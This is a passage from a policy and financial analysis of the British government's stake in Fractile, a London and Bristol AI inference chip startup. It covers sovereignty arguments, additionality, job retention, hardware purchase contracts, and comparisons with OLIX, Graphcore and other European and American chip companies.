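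The idea behind the "edge" is that other countries will be more careful about cutting Britain off if they need something from it. Fractile could provide that leverage only if its chip became so good that big foreign customers struggled to replace it. The government would also need a way to withhold the chip. Chips made in Taiwan could go straight to an American data centre without passing through Britain. But British export controls also cover some technical information, so ministers might be able to stop Fractile from sending new designs to the factory. Fractile has no product yet, so any such leverage is a long way off.

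A more modest hope is that Fractile would give British buyers a second source of chips. Whether that helps depends on what goes wrong:

| Problem | Would Fractile's chip help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia raises its prices or serves bigger customers first | Yes | British buyers could turn to another supplier |
| The United States restricts AI chip exports to Britain | Perhaps | The design is British, but American rules can also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology |
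| A war or blockade cuts off Taiwan | Probably not | Fractile's factory is likely to be there too |
| DRAM runs short around the world | Probably not | The chip avoids HBM but still needs custom DRAM |

The strongest objection to the government's argument is therefore that Fractile offers little protection if it shares a factory with Nvidia, because in the worst case both companies' supplies would probably fail together.

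The government could reply that whoever controls a design can choose where to have it made. TSMC has started making advanced chips in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel also manufacture for other companies. Britain can't tell Nvidia to move production, but it could ask and pay Fractile to do so. The hardware plan also promises a "trusted network" of manufacturers for British designers. But moving an advanced chip to another company's factory means redoing much of the design, which can take a year or more, so being able to switch manufacturers would help Britain prepare for a crisis more than respond to one.

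Some arguments for sovereign AI apply better to models than to chips. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes British firms that had started building on a leading AI model and lost access to it overnight because of a decision made in another country. It concludes that someone else holds "the off switch" if Britain rents its AI from abroad.

Foreign suppliers would find it harder to cut off chips than AI models, because a data centre that owns its GPUs can normally keep using them after the maker stops selling more. The harm would be gradual, as old machines broke down and foreign rivals bought faster ones. Fractile's chip wouldn't restore access to a foreign model that its owner had withdrawn. It would be useful for running models whose weights anyone can download, but existing GPUs can run those too.

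### Would Fractile have grown in Britain without the state?

Economists use the word additionality for whatever happens because of a public investment that would not have happened otherwise. The size of the investment is a poor guide to it. Suppose a company wants to raise £100 million and the state offers £10 million of that:

| What would have happened without the state | Money raised without it | Money the state added |
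|---|---|---|
| Another investor would have taken its place | £100 million | None |
| Nobody would have replaced it | £90 million | £10 million |
| The other investors would have lost confidence and pulled out | None | £100 million |

The British Business Bank argues that its funding is additional to private investment because Britain has too few investors able to make large investments in growing companies. Its witness told MPs that its old maximum of about £10 million made little difference in a big round, and the bank has since raised its limits. Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* agrees that seed funding hasn't been Britain's problem, and calls Sovereign AI's £500 million, spread over investments of up to £10 million, "not transformative on its own". It contrasts this with the EU's planned €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund, which intends to invest at least €100 million at a time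 and to lead rounds.

The shortage affects chip companies more than most. According to the hardware plan, they have high upfront costs, develop products slowly and wait a long time for returns, which makes them harder to finance than software companies. To help, the bank is investing up to £150 million in a new hardware fund, its largest commitment to any fund so far. An American firm, Playground Global, will run the fund from a new office in London or elsewhere in Britain, the firm's first outside the United States.

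This is a good argument for a British Business Bank, but Fractile is a poor example of the problem. Four American firms led its round. If the two public investors kept to their usual limits, they supplied between £11 million and £50 million of roughly £540 million. Even if nobody had replaced them, Fractile would still have raised about £490 million. The round also grew by $120 million, or about £90 million, between Bloomberg's report in August and the announcement in November, so private investors probably supplied much of the increase.

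Fractile had also raised $220 million in May, and neither public investor appeared on any published list of investors in that round. City AM's *Fractile lands $220m as ministers hail ‘vote of confidence’ in UK AI* reported that ministers welcomed the deal as a "vote of confidence" in British AI. They had a point, but a company that can attract so much private money needs the state's money less.

The state may still have helped by committing its money early, before the American firms had agreed to lead, which could have made them more confident. Its investment may also have helped Fractile in ways that money from California couldn't, because government departments and defence companies could be more willing to buy from a supplier that the state has examined. The shortage the bank describes is also partly a shortage of British money, and a company with only American shareholders may come under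 pressure to move to the United States. However, a combined stake of around 1% is unlikely to counter much pressure.

The state's earlier help probably made more difference than its investment in November. ARIA's £5 million award in 2024 was worth more than a third of the venture money Fractile had raised by then, and it came when the company had only simulations to show. Private investors might have replaced that award, but far less easily than they could have replaced the state's money in November.

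The government has promised to measure whether Sovereign AI works. In a ministerial answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*, it lists "mobilising private capital" and "anchoring" important AI companies in Britain among its tests. (The same answer explains that British Technology Investments Ltd, a government-owned company, makes the fund's equity investments, so that is the name to look for in Fractile's filings.)

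Judging Sovereign AI by how much private capital accompanies its investments could easily mislead. If the state put £30 million into Fractile, officials could report about £17 of private money for each public pound. The ratio would be higher for companies that were already popular with investors, so the state would score best on this test by joining rounds that didn't need its money. A fairer test would compare the companies Sovereign AI backed with similar ones it nearly backed, though the fund makes so few investments that this may never give a clear answer.

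The fund is also linked to one of Fractile's private investors. Kendall's letter names James Wise of Balderton Capital as chair of the Sovereign AI Unit, and Balderton bought shares in the November round. Public funds often recruit venture capitalists because they know the market, and nothing suggests that anyone acted improperly. It is unclear whether Wise still had the post in November or took part in the decision. But the link is another reason for the government to explain what its money added.

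### Will the jobs and profits stay?

Fractile's clearest commitment to Britain is its February 2026 pledge to spend £100 million in London and Bristol. The plan includes expanding its British team, according to Computer Weekly, and the government cited it as an example of its AI policy working. The state bought shares in Fractile too late to have caused the pledge, but the prospect of selling chips to the government might have helped, since ministers had announced a plan to buy them in November 2025.

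Neither Computer Weekly nor the Cabinet Office gives a job figure for the expansion. If half the expansion money paid for engineers who cost £150,000 a year each, including taxes and office space, it would support about 110 jobs for three years, but this is only a rough guess. Much of the money from the November round will probably go to manufacturers and suppliers abroad.

The only official job figure is a forecast of more than 450 across three companies. *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026), from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, links the jobs to the contracts of 6 December and doesn't divide them between Fractile and the other two suppliers. Private investment might have created some of the jobs anyway.

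If Fractile succeeds, keeping the business in Britain could matter much more to the public finances than owning 1% of it, because Britain could tax its profits. Suppose Fractile made £1 billion a year in profit and paid shareholders everything left after tax. A 1% stake would bring in less than £10 million. Corporation tax would bring in £250 million if Britain taxed all the profit at 25%, or £100 million if all of it qualified for the 10% rate on profits from patents.

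Sovereign AI mostly relies on incentives to keep companies in Britain. Its strategy describes investment and support as "building the roots" to keep them there. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the fund also pays the legal fees of any startup it works with that wants to restructure as a British company. Bristows, another law firm, wrote when the fund launched that its terms were not yet clear, and that other national funds often ask companies to keep their research in the country. Fractile and its two public investors have not announced any such condition, or any penalty if the company moves abroad.

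A small stake wouldn't prevent a sale either, so ministers would have to rely on the National Security and Investment Act. Southgate's *Investing in AI companies* explains that buyers of shares in some AI businesses must notify the government. The duty normally applies when a buyer's holding passes 25%, and a deal that needs approval has no legal effect without it. But a threat to jobs in Bristol wouldn't be grounds for blocking a sale. Britain let SoftBank buy Graphcore, another Bristol designer of AI chips, in 2024.

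A gradual move to the United States, made without a major announcement, would be harder to stop than a sale. Fractile could do most of its hiring in California, where many customers and investors are, and leave a smaller team in Britain. It could also put a new American parent company above the British one, as startups with American investors sometimes do.

Past sales suggest that jobs are more likely than ownership to stay in Britain. DeepMind still has its headquarters in London more than a decade after Google bought it. When SoftBank bought Arm, it made a legally binding promise to keep the headquarters in Cambridge and double the number of British staff within five years. A buyer that wants a team of specialist engineers has good reason not to relocate them. Profits are easier to move abroad, and in both cases most of the gains since the sale have gone to foreign shareholders.

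SoftBank made its promise about Arm under the rules for takeovers of listed companies, which don't normally apply to a private company like Fractile. To get a similarly useful condition from Fractile, the state would have to negotiate a contract, and it would have had the most bargaining power when Fractile still needed public money.

### The government as a customer

Under an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets an agreed standard. The seller can then spend money on development knowing it will have at least one customer. The British chip scheme was modelled on similar promises that governments made to buy COVID vaccines, according to aggregoctt's *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, a repost of a news article from November 2025. Kendall's letter describes the original offer as up to £100 million for AI hardware that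 reaches "a high-performance benchmark".

The June hardware plan raised this to £150 million for "novel, high-performance inference chips". The chips will go into a new £750 million national supercomputer, which will give British researchers, small companies and public bodies free computing time. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), in which the science department invited organisations to host the machine, divides the budget like this:

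| Purpose | Budget |
|---|---|
| Advance market commitment for new inference chips | £150 million |
| Later purchases of other specialised hardware | £250 million |
| Hardware from an established supplier, plus the data centre | £350 million |

The plan names Fractile among Britain's leading AI hardware companies and devotes a case study to it, and Fractile's chip is designed for inference. But Fractile wasn't certain to win government orders. Raconteur pointed out that the plan didn't require the government to buy from companies based in Britain, so foreign suppliers could have competed.

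The government had meant to award the contracts in the summer but announced them on 6 December. The contracts, worth £146.8 million, went to three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. OLIX is another chip startup that Sovereign AI has backed, and Lumai's processors use light to calculate. Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (2026) confirms that the contracts are separate from the investment in Fractile's shares and reports that the government hasn't disclosed how much each company will get. An equal split would give Fractile about £49 million, close to the most that the two public investors would have paid for shares under their usual limits.

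The state now has two quite different relationships with Fractile:

| | As a shareholder | As a customer |
|---|---|---|
| What the state gets | Probably about 1% of the company or less | Computing hardware for British researchers |
| What happens if the chip fails | The shares could become worthless | The state normally doesn't have to buy chips that miss the standard |
| What happens if the chip sells worldwide | The shares gain value | The state gets no part of the gain |
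| What Fractile gets | Cash now | Sales later, and a customer to show to others |

The contract reduces dependence more than the shares do. A customer with a signed order can usually insist on delivery or compensation, whereas a 1% shareholder can't demand chips if Anthropic wants to buy all of them. The machine will also be in Britain, where a foreign government would find it hard to cut it off.

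A national supercomputer could also help Fractile in a way that more investment couldn't, by letting buyers see how its chip performs on real work. As Business Quarter explains, chip companies have to pay for engineering, manufacturing and software before customers can try their products in working computer systems. The government is adding a smaller test machine at Durham University for £9.8 million, where British companies can demonstrate their hardware to customers and investors, according to the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026). If Fractile uses it and publishes the results, outsiders may finally be able to check its claims about speed.

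Neither side has published the terms that determine how much risk the government has passed to Fractile. The government might pay only for chips that arrive on time and pass the test, or it might pay part of the price in advance, which would help Fractile more but could leave taxpayers with a loss. If the performance standard is easy to meet, the purchase would be closer to a subsidy.

The contract is also small compared with Britain's need for chips, and with what AI companies buy. The first phase of the supercomputer will use up to 10 megawatts of power, while Anthropic's expanded deal with Google is for 3.5 gigawatts, 350 times as much. Fractile's chips will account for only part of the 10 megawatts. DSIT also wants a "spine" of general-purpose hardware from an established supplier, which will most likely be American.

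DSIT expects the first phase to go live in early 2028. Fractile's investors reportedly expect the company to increase production in the second half of 2027, which leaves only a few months to spare. If the first chips need a redesign, they probably will not be ready when the machine that the government is buying them for opens.

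## How the round compares with other European AI hardware raises

Fractile's $720 million round is the largest that any European designer of AI processors has announced. It is more than twice the size of the next largest, which another British company, OLIX, announced in August. At least one European data centre operator has raised more, so the round isn't Europe's largest for AI hardware if that category includes data centres.

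### Which rounds are comparable

The fairest comparison is with equity that a European company designing AI processors has raised in a single round.

*Dutch chipmaker Axelera reportedly in talks to raise another $400M* (Dina, 2026) puts the total that Axelera AI of Eindhoven has raised since 2021 at more than $450 million, including debt and grants. An equity-only total would leave those out, but neither total shows what an investor would pay for a share of the company.

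Comparing single rounds leaves out how much each company has raised in total. Graphcore, a Bristol chip designer, raised about $700 million over its life, similar to Fractile's single round, but needed several rounds to do it.

Nscale, a British data centre operator often called an AI infrastructure company, raised $1.1 billion in September 2025. It buys its chips from Nvidia, while Fractile designs its own, so investors in the two companies are taking very different risks. If a customer leaves, Nscale still has buildings, power connections and GPUs that it can rent to someone else, whereas Fractile would have little to sell if its chip failed.

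Oxford Quantum Circuits does design processors, but for quantum computing, which uses different physics and so far has little to do with running AI models. Wayve, a British self-driving company, develops AI and puts it in cars, using other companies' chips. Letting each of these groups in would change Fractile's rank as follows:

| Also included | Example | Its round | Fractile's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
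| Data centre operators | Nscale | $1.1 billion, September 2025 | Second at best |
| Quantum computer makers | Oxford Quantum Circuits | £260 million (about $347 million), June 2026 | Probably still first |
| Self-driving companies | Wayve | $1.05 billion, May 2024 | Second at best |
| All three | | | Third at best |

Kandou AI, a Swiss firm best known for technology that moves data between chips, is a borderline case. It raised $225 million, according to EPFL's *IC spinoff Kandou AI raises $225M for faster AI infrastructure*. It doesn't design the processors that do the calculating, so it is outside this comparison, but including it wouldn't change Fractile's rank.

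SiPearl, a French company, only just counts as an AI hardware company. Its first chip, Rhea1, is a general-purpose processor with 80 cores, meant mainly for supercomputers, but SiPearl also markets it for AI.

### The largest rounds so far

| Company | Date | Amount | Type of money | Valuation | Public investors | Product on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractile (UK) | November 2026 | $720 million | Equity | $7 billion, reported | Sovereign AI, British Business Bank | No |
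| OLIX (UK) | August 2026 | $312 million | Equity | $3.3 billion | Sovereign AI | No |
| Axelera AI (Netherlands) | February 2026 | Over $250 million | Equity | Not published | EIC Fund and three national investors | Yes |
| Graphcore (UK) | December 2020 | $222 million | Equity | $2.8 billion | None known | Yes |
| OLIX (UK) | February 2026 | $220 million | Equity | Over $1 billion | None named | No |
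| Fractile (UK) | May 2026 | $220 million | Equity | About $1 billion, reported | None named | No |
| SiPearl (France) | July 2025 | €130 million ($152 million) | Equity, perhaps with some loans | Not published | EIC Fund, French state | No |
| VSORA (France) | Spring 2025 | $46 million | Equity | Not published | EIC Fund | No |
| VSORA (France) | July 2026 | Not published | Equity | Not published | EIC Fund, Germany's SPRIND | No |

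(The EIC Fund makes equity investments for the European Innovation Council, the EU's programme for risky new technology.)

VSORA's July round is the only one of unknown size. VSORA describes it as an "interim" round and is preparing a larger one for 2027 (VSORA, 2026), so the July round was almost certainly far below $720 million.

The table omits some companies that design AI processors, such as Euclyd in the Netherlands and Openchip in Spain. However, the European Innovation Council's *Congratulations to Axelera AI, securing more than €200 million funding* (2026) calls Axelera's round the largest investment ever in an AI chip company in the EU. Any bigger EU round would have to date from the following nine months, and a company that had raised over $720 million would have little reason to hide it.

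*Axelera Raises $250M in Largest EU Semi Round Ever* (Ward-Foxton, 2026) reports a record for the EU, which excludes Britain. But Axelera's round was also larger than any earlier British round in the table. Graphcore's $222 million had been the largest for five years until Axelera narrowly passed it in February 2026. OLIX raised more than Axelera in August, and Fractile then raised more than twice as much as OLIX.

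Axelera may soon take second place. Dina, citing Bloomberg, reports that it is in talks to raise another $400 million.

European companies with a product on sale have not raised the most. Axelera had shipped to 500 customers by February but raised about a third as much as Fractile, probably because the two target different markets. Axelera's first chip, Metis, runs AI inside cameras, robots and drones, while Fractile wants to sell to the companies that run the largest models, and those companies spend far more on hardware.

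The schedules of the table's smaller companies are also evidence about Fractile's timetable. SiPearl announced in July 2025 that it had sent the design of Rhea1 to the factory. A year later, *SiPearl's long-awaited Rhea CPU finally gets in the lab* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the chip would be available at the end of 2026, about 17 months after the design was sent. VSORA sent its design to the factory in 2025 and was only "entering manufacturing" in July 2026. Axelera planned to launch its newer chip, Europa, before June 2026, according to Reuters' *European AI chip startup Axelera raises additional $250 million* (2026), but launched it in September.

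If Fractile sends its design to the factory at the end of 2026 and then takes as long as SiPearl, its chip will be ready around May 2028, not in the second half of 2027. Fractile has much more money than SiPearl, so it can hire more engineers and get a better place in the factory's queue, but it can't do much to speed up manufacturing.

### OLIX, the other British inference company

Of the companies in the table, OLIX is the most similar to Fractile. Both design inference chips in London and Bristol, both raised $220 million earlier in 2026, and both aim to deliver in the second half of 2027. Sovereign AI owns shares in both.

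James Dacombe founded OLIX in 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Photonic AI chip startup OLIX nabs $220M investment* (2026) reports that the Belgian venture firm Hummingbird Ventures led the February round. The August round raised £231.8 million from investors including the chip designer Arm and the trading firm Hudson River Trading, according to UKTN's *UK chip firm OLIX valued at more than £2bn after major investment* (2026).

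OLIX and Fractile have taken opposite approaches to memory. OLIX's first chip, DX-1, stores the model in SRAM, which Fractile apparently gave up because it holds too little. To make up for the limited space, OLIX spreads the model across a great many chips like a production line, with each chip working on one part, and connects them with light instead of copper.

OLIX says that DX-1 can produce over 10,000 tokens a second for each user of a model with 100 billion parameters. At that speed, a system that writes one token at a time has to finish each within a tenth of a millisecond. If every hop between chips took a microsecond, 100 hops would use up all of that time, leaving none for calculation. This is why OLIX is designing its own optical links and a compiler that plans every movement of data in advance.

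The weakness is the number of chips needed to hold a large model. A model with 10 trillion parameters of one byte each would fill more than 40,000 of Groq's first SRAM chips. OLIX's chip may hold several times as much as Groq's did, but the company has not published the chip's capacity. OLIX says it can run models of that size by linking several racks. A customer would still have to buy a very large system to run one copy of such a model, and would need many users to justify the cost.

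Fractile should need far fewer chips than OLIX because DRAM is much denser, but each chip will be harder to make. OLIX avoids both HBM and advanced packaging (methods of joining several pieces of silicon closely together), which are in short supply. Fractile's main risk is therefore in manufacturing, while OLIX's is in getting a huge number of simpler chips to work as one machine.

| | Fractile | OLIX |
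|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2022, by most accounts | 2024 |
| Where the model is stored | DRAM stacked on the processor | SRAM on the processor |
| Latest speed claim | Up to 10 times faster | Over 10,000 tokens a second per user |
| Raised in 2026 | $940 million | $532 million |
| Latest valuation | $7 billion, reported | $3.3 billion |
| Large private customer | Anthropic, reportedly | None named |

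OLIX's speed claim is the better of the two because it gives a model size and a speed per user, so a customer could test it. But OLIX has not delivered the chip.

Investors valued Fractile at about twice OLIX's valuation from three months earlier. The main reason is probably the reported Anthropic order, though Fractile is also two years older. The technology can hardly explain the difference, since neither company has a finished chip.

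The size of the state's stake in OLIX is unclear, as it is for Fractile. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) mentions a "nine-figure fundraise" but not how much Sovereign AI invested. OLIX's announcement, as TelecomTV reprinted it, doesn't list the fund among the investors, which suggests that the fund's investment was small.

It makes sense for the state to own some of each, because Fractile's approach has the advantage if models keep growing, and OLIX's does if stacking DRAM on processors proves too difficult. Sovereign AI (2026) praises OLIX for designing nearly the whole system itself. Balderton made much the same argument for Fractile, so the fund may simply like companies that work this way.

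### Graphcore

Graphcore is the obvious warning for Fractile's investors. Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded it in Bristol in 2016 to make a new kind of AI processor. The American venture firm Sequoia and Microsoft both invested, and Microsoft also offered Graphcore's chips to its cloud customers. In December 2020 Graphcore raised $222 million at a valuation of $2.8 billion. Less than four years later SoftBank bought it for an undisclosed price, reportedly around $600 million, less than investors had put in.

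Graphcore's chip had more than a thousand small cores, each beside its own SRAM. The 2020 version held about 900 megabytes, enough for a model with 450 million parameters of two bytes each. Many of the models in use when Graphcore designed the chip fit in that memory. But in the same year OpenAI published GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters would have filled almost 400 of the chips. Graphcore's systems could keep the rest of a model in ordinary DRAM outside the processor, but they read that DRAM far more slowly than a GPU reads HBM.

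Software was another obstacle. Researchers had written their models for Nvidia's GPUs, and moving them to Graphcore's chip took time and expertise. A customer would accept that trouble for a chip that was several times better at everything, but Graphcore's was better only at some things.

As a result, Graphcore's sales stayed tiny. In 2022 it had revenue of $2.7 million and a loss before tax of about $205 million. At that rate, its last big round would have lasted little more than a year. Microsoft reportedly stopped using its chips. Demand for AI chips took off in 2023, but buyers wanted Nvidia's. That year Graphcore warned that it needed new money, and it left China because of American export rules.

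Graphcore most resembles Fractile in its valuation. Investors in both companies bet that large AI companies would switch to an unfamiliar chip, and in both cases one famous customer made that switch seem closer. The bet on Fractile is bolder because its valuation is two and a half times Graphcore's peak, and Graphcore already had chips on sale when it reached that peak.

Fractile resembles Graphcore less in its technology. It seems to have moved from SRAM to stacked DRAM before selling anything, and its chip should hold the models that Graphcore's couldn't.

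Fractile's software task is also easier. Graphcore wanted researchers to train many kinds of models on its chip, so its software had to support whatever they invented. A company whose chip only runs finished models can concentrate on a few popular designs. If Anthropic adapted one model to Fractile's chip, it could serve that model to millions of users, which would justify a lot of engineering work.

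Fractile also has more time to get things right. At Graphcore's 2022 rate of loss, $720 million would last three and a half years, though volume production could use it up much faster.

The British government has also changed its approach. In 2023 Toon asked it to reserve part of its supercomputer budget for British chips. It didn't, and Isambard-AI, the supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, uses Nvidia chips. Fractile now has the kind of contract that Graphcore wanted. Such a contract probably wouldn't have saved Graphcore, because a few tens of millions of pounds would have covered only a few months of its losses.

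Graphcore's sale also shows who loses when a highly valued chip company disappoints. If Fractile sold for $600 million and the November investors had the right to be repaid first, Goodwin, the employees and the earlier investors would get nothing.

### American inference companies

American companies have raised similar or larger sums. The table gives one large round for each:

| Company | Date | Amount | Valuation | Product on sale |
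|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | February 2026 | $1 billion | $23 billion | Yes |
| Groq | September 2025 | $750 million | $6.9 billion | Yes |
| Fractile, for comparison | November 2026 | $720 million | $7 billion, reported | No |
| Etched | January 2026 | About $500 million, reported | About $5 billion, reported | No |
| MatX | February 2026 | $500 million | Not published | No |
| SambaNova | February 2026 | Over $350 million | Not published | Yes |
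| d-Matrix | November 2025 | $275 million | $2 billion | Yes |

SambaNova announced its round on 24 February, the same day Axelera announced what was then the European record. SambaNova raised about $100 million more, but its round was not among the year's largest in America. The SambaNova figure comes from *What are the latest funding news in the AI chip market?* (2026) by New Market Pitch, a market research blog and so a weaker source than a company announcement.

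Fractile's Series C is the only European round in the same range as the top four American ones. The six American rounds total about $3.4 billion. The European rounds of known size since September 2025 total about $1.7 billion, 42% of it from Fractile. The true gap is wider, because the American list is only a selection.

The gap matters because a chip costs about as much to develop in Europe as in California. Before it sells anything, a company has to pay for design software, several years of engineers' salaries and a set of factory masks (the stencils that print the circuits), and it has to pay for some of these again if it makes a serious mistake. A company with $700 million can afford to fail once and try again, while $50 million may cover only one attempt at an advanced chip.

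American firms led Fractile's round, so it is weak evidence that European investors have closed the gap. It does show that American investors will pay American prices for a company in London. OLIX is a better sign for European finance, because a Belgian firm led its first big round and several of the backers that increased their stakes in August are European.

Groq is the most useful American comparison on price. Investors valued it at about the same as Fractile, but Groq already had paying customers and chips running in data centres, so Fractile looks expensive by comparison. But prices for inference companies rose sharply after Groq's round. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hire its founder and other senior staff, reportedly for about $20 billion, almost three times Groq's September valuation. Cerebras's valuation also almost tripled between September and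 February. An investor in November 2026 could reasonably have thought that Fractile's valuation of $7 billion left room for a large profit.

A deal like Groq's would be an excellent result for Fractile's investors but awkward for the British government. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired many of the people who had built its chip, while Groq continued as a separate company. Ministers can use the National Security and Investment Act to review purchases of intellectual property as well as shares, so they might be able to stop a similar licence, but they couldn't stop Fractile's engineers from taking jobs at Nvidia.

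### Public investors elsewhere in Europe

Public investors are common in European chip rounds, and outside Britain they have usually had a larger role than in Fractile's. Four took part in Axelera's round, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Axelera AI secures more than $250 million funding*: the EIC Fund, Invest-NL of the Netherlands, Belgium's federal investment company SFPIM, and CDP Venture Capital, which belongs mostly to Italy's state development bank. All four had also invested earlier, when Axelera was smaller and private money was harder to find.

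The EIC Fund also invested in SiPearl and in both of VSORA's rounds. It normally invests alongside private firms and takes a minority stake, much as the British Business Bank does. British companies can't apply to the EIC Fund for equity, even though Britain rejoined the EU's research programme in 2024, so Fractile had to seek public investment from British funds.

SiPearl depended more on public money than Fractile does. The EIC Fund contributed €15 million of the first €90 million, according to the EIB (2023), the EU's lending bank, and the French government invested too. SiPearl's *Final closing of €130m Series A with Cathay Venture from Taiwan* (2025) reports that the round closed in July 2025 with another €32 million of new money. Because SiPearl took more than two years to raise €130 million, it had a much clearer case for state help than Fractile does.

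Governments have also invested across borders. SPRIND, the German federal agency for breakthrough innovation, invested in the French company VSORA. Germany may not gain jobs from a company based near Paris, but it gets another European supplier. Britain's funds look for companies with a strong presence in Britain, so they can't invest abroad in the same way.

In quantum computing, France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, was even one of three lead investors in a €115 million round for Quobly (2026), a company in Grenoble. A state that leads a round can't defend its terms simply by saying that private investors negotiated them.

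The EU also gives chip companies large grants. Axelera can receive up to €61.6 million for Titania, a chip for data centres and supercomputers. It is seeking hundreds of millions of dollars more through a scheme for "important projects of common European interest", in which national governments normally pay and the European Commission approves the aid.

The Titania grant is worth at most about $72 million, close to the $65 million or so that an equal one-third share of Britain's hardware contracts would be worth. But a grant pays for development even if nobody wants the finished chip, so it is more useful than a purchase contract to a company short of cash, though it protects taxpayers less.

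The EU has tried something similar to Britain's plan to buy from its own chip designers. SiPearl's Rhea1 chip is meant for JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany. JUPITER opened in September 2025, when Rhea1 was still more than a year from being available, and has done its AI work on Nvidia's chips. Britain's new supercomputer could easily open before its British chips are ready and rely on Nvidia's too.
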